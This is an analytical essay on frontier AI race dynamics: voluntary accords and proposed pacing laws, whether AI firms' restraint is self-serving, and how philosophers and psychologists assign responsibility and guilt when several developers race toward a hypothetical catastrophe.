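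Four days later, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord's subjects include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company had the controls it claimed. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored a bad audit would risk only its reputation. Trump could sign it and still reject a slowdown, because better controls need not slow any company down.

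By November, Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law on frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly improving themselves), and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. A law would partly solve the problem that makes voluntary limits fragile, because each American company would know its competitors faced the same penalties, but it would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

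He describes the measures Anthropic has already taken as first steps towards voluntarily following the proposed framework. The largest known sacrifice is the delay of at least six weeks to its next flagship model that UA.News reported. In February the company had given up its promise to pause even if it had no significant lead, and nine months later it was slowing down somewhat without waiting for a law. The two decisions are compatible because a delay of a few weeks risks far less than an open-ended pause, and Anthropic can end it if rivals do not respond. The first mover in a stag hunt can limit its losses this way while it finds out whether others will follow.

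### Are the companies only protecting themselves?

Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy. Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of the filing that American regulators require for a public share offering. When a company calls its technology dangerously powerful, it also tells investors that the technology is powerful. A sceptic can see a commercial motive in Amodei's claim that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

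The timing also suited the leaders. In Alberto's judgement, Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that other companies would struggle to catch up, and China was too far behind to threaten the Western lead. A limit on speed could preserve that order, depending on how the parties wrote it. The leader would stay ahead if everyone had to slow down by the same proportion, but would have to wait while others caught up if the limit applied only above a certain level of capability. The second kind of limit would therefore be better evidence of good faith.

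Regulation can favour established companies because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's money. Suppose that evaluators, audits and risk assessments cost a developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend half. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending rules to serve the industry they are supposed to control. His proposals are aimed at frontier companies, so most small developers would avoid the expense, but a newcomer that tried to reach the frontier would have to pay it.

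Competition law also makes it harder for companies to agree on restraint. If Anthropic and OpenAI privately agreed to release better models more slowly, their customers would wait longer and each company would face less pressure to cut prices. Antitrust authorities exist to stop competitors from making deals with these effects, and they cannot simply accept the companies' word that the purpose is safety. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Government supervision could distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel, but the companies' joint restraint would then depend on a president who has rejected a slowdown.

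The best reply to the sceptics is that an agreement can be useful even if the motives behind it are selfish. In a stag hunt, restraint is stable because each side expects to profit from it, and a company that earns money by being careful has less reason to cheat than one making a sacrifice. The sceptics' explanation also fits some of Anthropic's actions better than others. Warning about powerful AI gives the company free publicity. But letting outsiders watch how it trains its models could reveal embarrassing failures, and postponing a flagship model gives competitors time. Those two steps are hard to explain as publicity alone, although a company preparing to sell shares might accept those drawbacks to look trustworthy.

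In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's restraint is too weak to justify its part in the race. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Zvi concludes that Anthropic prompts others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, which is a bad trade if the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks the example would have less force.

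Amodei says other companies do copy good practices, and his evidence is that they take an interest when his recruits tell them why they chose Anthropic. Zvi likes this effect but worries that applicants may cite a practice to please Anthropic, since they know it looks for people who fit its culture. Other companies may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Even if Amodei is right, his evidence concerns practices that help a company hire. A long pause would help the company's competitors, so they would have much less reason to copy it.

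## Who is responsible when each participant could blame the race?

Suppose five developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, are racing to build transformative AI. Each has cut back on testing to keep up with the others, and all five have built systems with the same dangerous flaw. Cedar deploys first, and its system causes a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. The other four systems were due for release within weeks, and investigators find that any of them would have done the same. Cedar's directors say that someone else would have caused the disaster if they hadn't. The other four companies point out that their systems harmed nobody. Inside Cedar, the engineers followed instructions, the managers trusted the engineers' tests, and the directors trusted the managers.

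The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He later applied the idea to oil spills and bank failures. Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each did, while blaming only individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the harm.

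Thompson still thinks that investigators can find responsible individuals more often than people suppose. He starts from the standard view that someone is morally responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Participants in a race can dispute each condition by saying that their own choice made no difference, that nobody knew the system was dangerous, or that competition left them no alternative.

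### "Someone else would have done it"

Cedar's directors use the replaceability argument, and their facts are right. Thompson answers that if the argument excuses Cedar, it would also have excused Birch or Elm had they gone first, so nobody could ever be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. Cedar's release meets this condition. He also recommends describing the outcome more precisely, because another company might have caused "the catastrophe" but could not have skipped Cedar's tests.

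This shows that the argument has an unacceptable conclusion, but not where its reasoning fails. Glover (1975) thought the argument very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on his paper, Glover accepted that an act that really makes no difference is not wrong, but objected that people often think their acts make no difference when they do.

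One source of error is what Glover called a size illusion, in which an act seems to make no difference because the problem is so large. A donor cannot end a famine, but the donation may still help someone. An engineer who leaves Cedar will not stop the race, but her departure might delay the release by a week, and testers might find the flaw in that week. Glover also described spirals, in which a small act has larger effects because others respond to it, as when a political party loses votes because it has been losing votes. A few resignations could start a spiral if they convinced other engineers that they could refuse too.

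Some contributions to a harm are too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes a whole plate, each robs one villager of lunch. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can detect what any one bandit took, but the village still loses all 10,000 beans. Glover concluded that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the total harm, or one lunch. Similarly, if a thousand engineers each take a shortcut that adds a risk too small to measure, we cannot count every contribution as zero.

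But the beans example doesn't help with Cedar, because one flawed system was enough to cause the catastrophe and the other four would have added nothing. Parfit (1984) discusses this kind of case in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms nobody.

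He defines the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If only four of our developers had held back, the fifth would still have caused the disaster, so the group is all five. A sixth company with a safe system would not belong to it. The definition includes the four companies whose systems harmed nobody, just as it includes a poisoner whose victim is shot before the poison works. But the poisoner has already acted, whereas these companies had only planned their releases, so any blame they deserve must rest mainly on the tests they had already cut.

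Parfit also thought it a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer should not disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If an AI engineer could reduce the risk of human extinction by one in a million, the expected benefit would be about 8,000 lives. But in a race, it is hard to know whether a given choice reduces the risk at all. Resigning could increase it if a less careful engineer took her place.

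Replaceability is a good reason for some choices. In one of Parfit's examples, four people are enough to work a lift that will save a hundred miners, and a fifth person could save ten others elsewhere. She should save the ten, even though she could join the four and claim a fifth of the credit for saving a hundred. Similarly, a safety researcher whose colleagues would do the same work equally well should look for work that would otherwise go undone.

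In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft from 1988, Parfit withdrew his appeal to what groups do. He argued that the two gunmen together act wrongly, but that neither does so individually if we judge by all the facts. Blame is separate because it depends on what each had reason to believe. A gunman who didn't know about the other intended to shorten the victim's life and deserves blame for that. If each was certain that the other would shoot, each gunman's blame depends on why he fired anyway.

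On this later view, Cedar's defence depends on its evidence about its rivals. Parfit argued that when restraint cannot make things worse, each person ought to hold back if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. If holding back could make things worse when too few others join, the chance must be large enough to justify that risk. A developer in a stag hunt makes a similar calculation, except that it considers its own losses rather than everyone's. Cedar must therefore show that when it cut its tests, it had good reason to expect that its rivals were about to deploy. Showing afterwards that they were is not enough.

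### Measuring each developer's part

Some writers have tried to give responsibility a number. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have had to switch before any one vote mattered. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as

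1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Each voter's responsibility is 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the landslide.

For five developers that all race, the result depends on how many reckless companies it takes to cause a disaster.

| What the disaster required | *k* | Each developer's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **All five racing** | 0 | 1 |
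| **Any three racing** | 2 | 1/3 |
| **Any one deploying, and all five deploy at once** | 4 | 1/5 |

These numbers are not shares of a fixed total. In the first row they add up to 5, because every developer could have prevented the disaster alone.

In the original story Cedar deployed first, which resembles Chockler and Halpern's example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Billy's responsibility is zero because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy's is 1/2 if we consider only situations that could have arisen, since Billy would have had to hold on to his rock for her throw to be decisive. It is 1 if we can suppose that Billy's rock missed. By the same reasoning, Cedar's responsibility is either 1/5 or 1, and the other four have zero responsibility. Chockler and Halpern admit that a court would probably hold Billy partly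 responsible too.

They define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to have, given what it believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

Suppose Cedar's directors think there is a 10% chance that the systems are dangerous. They also think that either all four rivals will deploy at the same time as Cedar or none will, and that these outcomes are equally likely. If the systems are dangerous, Cedar's responsibility will be 1/5 if the rivals deploy and 1 if they don't, which averages 0.6. Its blame is a tenth of that, or 0.06. If the directors had been sure that all four rivals would deploy, its blame would have been 0.02. A company could therefore lower its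 blame by persuading itself that its rivals were reckless. To prevent this, one can calculate blame from what the company should have believed, just as a lawyer might judge a doctor who failed to read about a drug's side effects by what the doctor should have known.

The formula leaves out a great deal, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. It ignores intentions and the alternatives an agent had, so it cannot settle whether Truman was wrong to use the atom bomb. It also ignores the size of each contribution. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and either load would have broken it. Each has a responsibility of 1/2, but a version of the formula that weights the contributions gives 0.9 and 0.1. (In their own version the porch can bear 999 pounds. Both loads are then necessary, so the formula gives each person 1, not the 1/2 they report.)

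Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility has a more serious problem when applied to a race. If ten developers deployed dangerous systems at once instead of five, the responsibility of each would fall from 1/5 to 1/10, although the world would be no safer. A company could reduce its own score by encouraging others to be reckless. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. American law doesn't generally reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because there was another. If Suzy and Billy are jointly and severally liable for breaking a bottle, its owner can recover the full price from Suzy if Billy can't pay.

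### Does sharing a decision weaken restraint?

People seem to become less restrained when their own choice is less likely to matter. In the main experiment in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020), participants could receive money for agreeing to the killing of mice. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which died if at least one person chose the money. The fraction who agreed to the killing was significantly larger in the groups than among those who decided alone.

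More mice would die under the group rule even if people behaved the same way. If each person has a 20% chance of taking the money, a mouse dies in 20% of individual decisions, but all eight die in 83% of groups. People would have to be more careful in groups to keep the mice equally safe, but they were less careful.

Whether the participants were wrong about their influence depends on what they expected of each other. If each of the other seven refuses with probability *q*, one more refusal saves 8*q*⁷ mice on average. At *q* = 0.5 this is about 0.06 of a mouse, so refusing is almost pointless. At *q* = 0.8 it is about 1.7 mice, while someone deciding alone can save only one. The two are equal at *q* ≈ 0.74. A person who trusted the others to refuse would have had more reason to refuse in the group than alone, as in a stag hunt.

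As in the groups of eight, one reckless choice among the five developers is enough for a disaster. We can only infer that company directors would respond as the experiment's participants did. The participants decided simultaneously about animals, for money, whereas directors talk to each other, face lawsuits and may die in the disaster themselves.

Experiments on the replaceability argument have had mixed results. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied whether people justify selfish acts by saying that a competitor would otherwise take the deal. Their data are consistent with a clear social norm limiting this excuse. But in other experimental markets, restraint has collapsed even though participants knew the norm. If norms do limit the excuse, a shared standard for testing AI could have some effect before anyone enforces it, because a company that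 skipped the tests could no longer say that the whole industry accepted this.

The cause of such effects is easy to misread. In 2013, Falk and Szech reported, also from decisions about mice, that market interaction erodes moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main effect but added further conditions and found that repeated play, not the market, had caused the erosion. Their criticism concerns the market experiment, not the one with groups of eight, but it raises the question of whether repetition has a similar effect on AI developers, who repeatedly choose between speed and safety.

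### Which excuses work?

Philosophers distinguish an excuse, which reduces the blame for a wrong act, from a justification, which means the act was not wrong. The two need different evidence. Developers who say they were under pressure or did not know are offering excuses. Those who say that racing kept a worse company from winning, or brought benefits the world needed, are offering justifications.

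Competitive pressure reduces blame only to the extent that it removed real alternatives. Thompson compares officials who say "I had no choice" to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain does choose, but among bad options, so we have to ask what other options he had. In Thompson's example, regulators may have had to allow deep-water drilling, but they could have made the companies spend more on safety. Similarly, Cedar may have been unable to leave the race, but it could have delayed its release by six weeks, let outsiders test the system, or offered to stop if its rivals did.

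The size of the loss matters too. A company can hardly say that a loss as small as the 1.5% in Fudenberg and Koh's example compelled it to endanger millions of people. Bankruptcy would be a better excuse, but the victims still stood to lose much more. Cedar's haste also added to the pressure on the other four. Each company may deserve some leniency for the pressure it was under, but it is also responsible for the pressure it put on the rest.

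Ignorance excuses a developer only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson holds executives responsible if they should have known that the kind of mistake that led to a disaster was likely, for example because employees had strong incentives to finish quickly. They need not have foreseen the particular mistake. Cedar's directors therefore can't defend themselves by saying nobody told them about the flaw if they cut the tests that would have found it. AI leaders who have publicly put the risk of losing control at 10% or more can't claim that a disaster was unforeseeable, though a junior engineer who had seen only one harmless component could claim this more plausibly.

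People with good intentions tend to overestimate how much those intentions count. Most people would blame a malicious developer more than a careless one. But in Parfit's draft, what someone should do depends on what they have reason to believe, and unreasonable beliefs cannot justify an act. If Cedar's founders wanted to save humanity but had no good evidence that their system was safe, they were still reckless.

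In Tan's model, the wish to prevent a worse winner produces the saviour premium, and this wish can be a real justification. In an example of Parfit's, X has tricked someone into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit concludes that Y should do it. The man loses nothing important, someone else lives, and X is the real murderer. If Birch was certain to cause a catastrophe, and Cedar's system was safer and could prevent it, Cedar could compare itself to Y.

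The comparison holds only if Birch would have raced whatever Cedar did. If each company raced only because it expected the other to, neither was like someone reacting to poison that had already been given. They could have avoided the disaster by holding back, so by Parfit's definition they caused it together. Cedar also needs evidence that its own system was safer. Even if Cedar was justified in racing, it was justified in taking only the shortcuts it needed to get ahead.

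The last defence is that delay would have let people die. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would quickly have prevented all of these deaths, a year's delay would have led to 60 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the required reduction would be 0.075 percentage points.

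The argument is much stronger if the feared disaster is smaller. A year's delay that cost 6 million lives would have to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by 6 percentage points to be justified. This matters for blame because only a limited catastrophe would leave anyone to blame the developers. But the people who risked dying in it may not be the ones who would have benefited from avoiding the delay, and nobody asked them. A developer that relied on this defence would also have to show that it had weighed the lives at stake separately from its own lost sales.

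### Starting, joining and triggering

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues shows why the order in which developers enter a race may matter. In its no-information case, with enmity and μ both at 1, a single team takes complete precautions, so the risk of disaster is zero. The second developer to enter adds the most risk, raising it to 50%, because there is no race without it. The fifth raises it only from 75% to 80%.

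Once all five are racing, however, any one of them would lower the risk by only five points if it left. This is the right figure for a company deciding whether to leave, because its choice can't change the past. The Shapley value, which Halpern was exploring as an improvement on 1/(*k* + 1), is another possibility for dividing the blame or the bill afterwards. It averages the difference each participant makes to the risk over every order in which the five could have entered. Here that gives 16 points each, which add up to the total risk of 80%.

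The Shapley value does not depend on who started the race, which may matter for blame. A company that boasts that superintelligence is near can draw in rivals who would otherwise have stayed out, and it cannot then use the pressure from them as an excuse. How much blame it deserves depends on what it could have foreseen. Chockler and Halpern describe a legal example in which one man throws a lit cigarette into dry undergrowth, another deliberately pours oil on the dying flames, and the forest burns down. The legal scholars Hart and Honoré hold that only the second man caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern count the first as a cause too if the second would not have acted without seeing the flames, but think the first may deserve little blame. The first man is a closer match for a company that started a race when nobody expected dangerous AI than for one that started it after public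 warnings.

A company that joins late knows more, because it can see that others are cutting corners and that its arrival will make them cut more. But in a crowded field, its arrival may make little difference, and it might even improve matters by bringing better safety practices. A late entrant is therefore less to blame if it chose a pace that did not force others to speed up.

Triggering the disaster attracts the most attention, but it may be largely a matter of luck. If all five developers took the same risks with the same knowledge, Cedar differed only in its release date. Parfit contrasts two views of such cases. On what he calls the Causal View, blame depends partly on the harm someone actually does. On the Kantian View, it depends only on what they intended and tried to do. He describes running upstairs after leaving a baby in the bath, feeling that he won't know how badly he has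 acted until he sees whether the baby is alive. He thinks we should resist this feeling. (Parfit actually doubted that anyone deserves punishment at all, but he thought that if anyone does, it cannot depend on luck.)

If the Kantian View is right, the public should blame the other four developers as much as Cedar for the risks they took. Cedar might deserve more blame for another reason, such as because its directors ignored a warning that its engineers saw on the last day. It might also have to pay more, since liability does not depend only on blame. But if regulators punished only the developer whose system failed, the others, who had been lucky, would not learn that they were wrong to take their risks.

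### Taking part

Parfit originally thought that people can act wrongly by belonging to a group that does harm, though he later gave this up. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reviews the debate over this view. One critic, Eggleston, claims that it commits Parfit to accepting that mere participation can matter morally, which conflicts with his reasons for refusing to divide the credit for a rescue among the rescuers.

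In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that a person is accountable for harm a group does if he intentionally takes part in what the group is doing, even if his own contribution makes no difference. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that any single crew could have stayed home without changing the result, but each crew intended to do its part in the raid.

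This fits the people inside a company. A Cedar engineer who improves the model's memory intends to help Cedar build and release it, so the release is partly hers even if a colleague could have done the same work. She may be less to blame than the directors, who knew more and had more control. An engineer on the safety team also takes part in the project, but may have been trying to prevent what went wrong.

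Kutz's idea fits the five companies less well. Alder's directors are not trying to do their part in a joint project, and they would be glad if the other four companies gave up. The companies are more like drivers who pollute a city without any common plan. Kutz treats such cases separately and finds a weaker basis for accountability in them. So complicity can connect an engineer to what her company did, but it does not easily make Alder accountable for what Cedar did.

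### Can the group itself be guilty?

In 1946 the German philosopher Karl Jaspers distinguished four kinds of guilt in *The Question of German Guilt*. Criminal guilt comes from breaking the law, and courts decide it. Political guilt falls on all citizens of a state for what the state did, and they must bear the consequences, such as reparations. Moral guilt belongs to individuals, who answer to their own conscience. Metaphysical guilt comes from a failure of solidarity with other human beings. A survivor may feel it simply for being alive after others were murdered. Jaspers thought that a whole people could be politically liable but not criminally or morally guilty.

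After the catastrophe, a court might convict one of Cedar's managers of falsifying a test. The country that let the companies race might owe compensation to others, and its citizens would have to pay for it through taxes even if they had voted against the government. Neither the conviction nor the compensation would make every citizen or every AI engineer morally guilty.

Hannah Arendt was more suspicious of shared guilt. "Where all are guilty, nobody is," she wrote in an essay on collective responsibility. She had seen innocent Germans declare themselves guilty, which helped to hide the guilty ones. She thought people can be guilty only of what they did themselves, but can be politically responsible for acts of their community that they had no part in. Amodei suggested that every leading AI company should treat the attack on Hugging Face as its own. In Arendt's terms, this makes sense if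 it means accepting responsibility for preventing another attack. If it meant that all the companies were equally guilty, it would take attention away from what OpenAI did.

Arendt's objection does not rule out a guilty organisation. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be responsible if it faces a moral choice, can judge the evidence about that choice, and controls what it does. They point out that a group's judgement can differ from that of every member. Suppose Cedar's rules commit it to releasing a system if its board finds that three conditions are met, and the board votes on each one separately.

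| | Were the tests adequate? | Will the safeguards hold? | Could we shut it down? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules require release |

Cedar releases the system although every director thinks it should not. If we could blame only individuals for their own judgements, nobody would be to blame for the release. List and Pettit would hold the company responsible as well. The directors may still be to blame for adopting a rule that allowed this, or for not objecting when they saw the result. Parfit would consider only these individual faults, since he thought only individuals make decisions or deserve blame. Thompson thinks this dispute matters less in practice, because a court can fine a company whether or not it is a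 moral agent, and its members will bear the cost either way.

Five competing developers have no board that could decide for all of them, so the industry is not a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. It also does not meet Margaret Gilbert's account, in which a group forms when people jointly commit to act as a single body and none of them can cancel the commitment alone. The companies that signed the White House Accord may have taken a small step towards a joint commitment. By Gilbert's reasoning, each signatory could rebuke another for breaking the accord even though no court would enforce it. But they did not commit to slowing down, so a signatory that raced would not be breaking a promise to the others.

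Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that an unorganised group may still be responsible for failing to organise. She describes three passers-by who find a man trapped and bleeding under a collapsed building. They could free him together, but they disagree about how, and he dies. Held doubts that we can blame them for not using a particular method, since the right one was not obvious, but she thinks we can blame them for not forming a group that could choose one.

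This seems to be the best argument that the industry as a whole is at fault. Nobody knows the right speed for AI development, so rivals who choose different speeds may all be acting reasonably. But after more than a thousand employees publicly asked for a way to control the speed, no leading company can say it had not noticed the need. Competition law and opposition from governments limit what the companies can do together, and reduce their blame to that extent. Those governments then share responsibility for the failure to organise.

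Thompson's remedy is similar to Held's, but he wants to name individuals. He observes that even after investigators have blamed everyone they fairly can, the harm may be far greater than all the individual faults combined. He therefore proposes making particular people responsible for finding dangerous defects in how an organisation works and getting them corrected. They must be independent enough to resist pressure and close enough to the organisation to know what is happening. This is difficult because insiders tend to learn more by making friends, which can weaken their independence. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do part of this job. But an evaluator inside Cedar could see only Cedar's shortcuts, and someone would also have to watch how the five companies were affecting one another. If nobody has that task when a catastrophe comes, Thompson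 would blame the people who knew it was needed and had the authority to assign it.

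## Does feeling guilty, or being blamed, make people cooperate afterwards?

Suppose the public blames Cedar for the catastrophe, and many of its engineers feel guilty. The engineers might press the company to compensate the victims' families, and to agree with Alder, Birch, Dogwood and Elm to build the next system more slowly. Only the agreement would help prevent another race, but psychologists have much better evidence that guilt leads people to compensate those they have harmed than that it leads them to make such agreements.

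### Feeling guilty for one's group

*Antecedents and Consequences of Group-Based Guilt* (Doosje, Branscombe and colleagues, 2006) defines collective guilt, in the psychologists' sense, as guilt that comes from belonging to a group whose behaviour one sees as illegitimate. To feel it, a Cedar engineer must think of the company as "we", accept that it caused the harm, and regard the harm as unjust. She is more likely to act on her guilt if she sees something she can still repair.

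People feel more guilt when they learn that their own group was responsible for harm. Sekerdej and Giner-Sorolla (2022), in *Members of Transgressor Groups Prefer Reparations to Come from Third Parties*, gave 348 Americans one of two texts about threats to democracy in the Dominican Republic. One described American military interventions against elected leaders, and the other described local corruption without mentioning the United States. Average guilt was 3.15 among those who read about the interventions and 2.27 among those who read about corruption, on scales that ended at 5 or 6.

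Caring about Cedar gives someone a reason to feel guilty on its behalf, but caring a great deal also gives them a reason to reject the accusation. In 1998, Doosje and the same three co-authors had Dutch participants read a negative, a positive or a mixed account of the Dutch colonisation of Indonesia. People felt most guilt after the negative account and least after the positive one, however attached they were to the Netherlands. Attachment mattered only when the account was mixed, which let readers choose which half to dwell on. In that case, the less attached felt guiltier. The record of an AI disaster would probably be mixed too, because the companies' systems would also have done a lot of good and experts would disagree about the causes. If the Dutch result carries over, Cedar's most loyal employees would then feel the least guilt.

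Who makes an accusation also matters. In 2006, 233 Dutch students read a thoroughly negative page about the colonisation. About half believed that Dutch historians had written it, and the rest believed that American historians had. Among those who believed the historians were Dutch, students more attached to their country felt more guilt (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, a small effect), but attachment made no significant difference among the rest. Students also found the Americans less credible, at 3.96 on a seven-point scale against 4.71 for the Dutch, and those most attached to their country believed the Americans least.

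The accusation from inside changed which students felt guilty, but average guilt was the same whichever historians they read. The more attached students were, the less they wanted the Dutch government to give Indonesia more money, and this held equally for both sources. Doosje and colleagues measured attachment but did not manipulate it, so some other difference between the students, such as their politics, could explain part of the pattern.

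### Guilt and cooperation in the laboratory

Ketelaar and Au (2003) tested whether guilt changes how people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Participants first played 40 rounds, which showed how cooperative each was. Some then wrote about an event that made them feel guilty, while others described an ordinary day. In another 40 rounds, guilt made previously uncooperative players more cooperative. The event they wrote about had nothing to do with the game, so they were not simply repaying the other player.

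De Hooge and colleagues (2007) repeated the test with a different game and added shame. Two players have ten coins each, and a coin is worth twice as much to the other player as to its owner. If both keep all their coins, each ends up with the value of ten coins, and if both give them all away, each ends up with the value of twenty. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which players can choose how much to cooperate. The experiment compared 42 people who felt guilt with 45 who felt shame and 39 in a neutral state. Another experiment, with 129 people, measured everyday cooperation. Guilt increased cooperation in both experiments, but shame did not.

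Guilt can also affect people before they have done any harm. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho et al., 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) describes an experiment with 7,978 people. Each participant chose between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money with a stranger, who had no say. Some participants knew how their choice would affect the stranger, while others could choose not to find out, although the information was free. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 60% chose generously when they had the information, compared with 41% when they could avoid it.

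Molho and colleagues treat the information as a way of inducing guilt, but it might also have aroused sympathy. Their best evidence for guilt is that the information had more effect on people who scored high on a questionnaire about how guilty they would feel after various offences. The result bears on the anticipated guilt *c* in the first section and shows how easily people can escape it. AI leaders may behave the same way, although this is an inference. If they do, a company that skips a safety test saves time and also avoids learning something that would have made going ahead uncomfortable.

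These experiments concern individuals. *Emotion and intergroup cooperation* (Nunney, 2022) notes that groups commonly trust and cooperate less than individuals in economic games, so guilt between groups has to overcome more distrust and reluctance to cooperate. *Intergroup Emotional Exchange* (Shore, Rychlowska and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens after one group betrays another's trust. In its game, a player sends lottery tickets to a member of another team, the experimenters triple the number, and the receiver decides how many to return.

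Participants first watched a teammate, who was secretly working with the experimenters, receive 21 tickets and return none. In some groups she then sighed and said she no longer felt good about it, in others she laughed and said she was pleased, and in the rest she showed no emotion. Each participant then played a round against another member of the opposing team, who appeared to have sent 4 tickets. Participants returned 4.0 tickets on average if their teammate had expressed guilt and 2.8 if she had shown no emotion. Even in the guilt groups, the opposing player got back on average only what they had sent, with no share of the gain.

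The teammate's remark worked partly by making the participants feel guilty too. In the race, Cedar's chief executive may likewise be able to spread guilt among employees who had no part in the decision to deploy. But the 147 participants were risking only their team's chance of winning £100, while Cedar's employees would be risking their jobs.

### How large is the effect?

Tang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *The association between guilt and prosocial behavior*, combined the results of many such studies. They analysed 54 correlations, which show whether people who report more guilt are also more helpful. Separately, they analysed 38 comparisons from experiments that made some people feel guilty and not others. Researchers usually report the result of an experiment as *d*, the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. The formula

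*r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 4)

puts it on roughly the same scale as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| | Correlation with reported guilt | Effect of inducing guilt |
|---|---|---|
| **Repairing the harm** | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| **Helping the victim** | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| **Helping someone else** | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| **All helpful behaviour, individual guilt** | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| **All helpful behaviour, collective guilt** | 0.38 | 0.17 |

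Most of the correlations are at least twice as large as the experimental effects. One likely reason is that considerate people tend both to feel guilty and to help others, even if their guilt doesn't cause the help. Another is that many of the correlations come from questionnaires that cover both guilt and support for compensation in one sitting, and people like to give consistent answers.

In experiments, guilt makes people treat their victim better but has little or no effect on how they treat others. The average person made to feel guilty treats the victim better than about 68% of people in the comparison group would, and treats someone else better than about 55% would, where 50% would mean no effect. The difference between these two effects is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.009), but the small effect on others might be.

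The experimental evidence on collective guilt consists of only four comparisons, and their average effect is so uncertain that it could be zero. Correlations for collective guilt are more numerous but range from −0.35 in one sample to 0.66 in several others.

Cooperation has received even less attention. Tang and colleagues found only four correlations between guilt and cooperation, covering 290 people in total. The correlations average 0.26 but range from −0.38 among 25 adolescents to 0.57 among 93 children. Their analysis of experiments has no category for cooperation, and they counted the two experiments by de Hooge and colleagues under "helping" and "other" behaviour.

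The same analysis gives a reason for caution about the classic experiments. Ketelaar and Au induced guilt by having people recall a past event, as did de Hooge and colleagues. Across 17 comparisons that used this method, the average *d* was 0.09, which is not reliably different from zero. But Ketelaar and Au found their effect among uncooperative people, and an effect that occurs only in some people may not show up in an average over everyone. If guilt works mainly on uncooperative people, that would be encouraging, since one reckless developer is enough for a race.

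Most research on collective guilt asks people what they would support, so it doesn't show whether guilty people do what they say they will. In the experiments, guilt had little effect on donations (*d* = 0.11) or practical help (*d* = 0.07), which are both closer to action than stated attitudes are. But in 14 of those 15 comparisons the recipient was not the victim, which may be why the effects were small.

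### Who pays for the repair?

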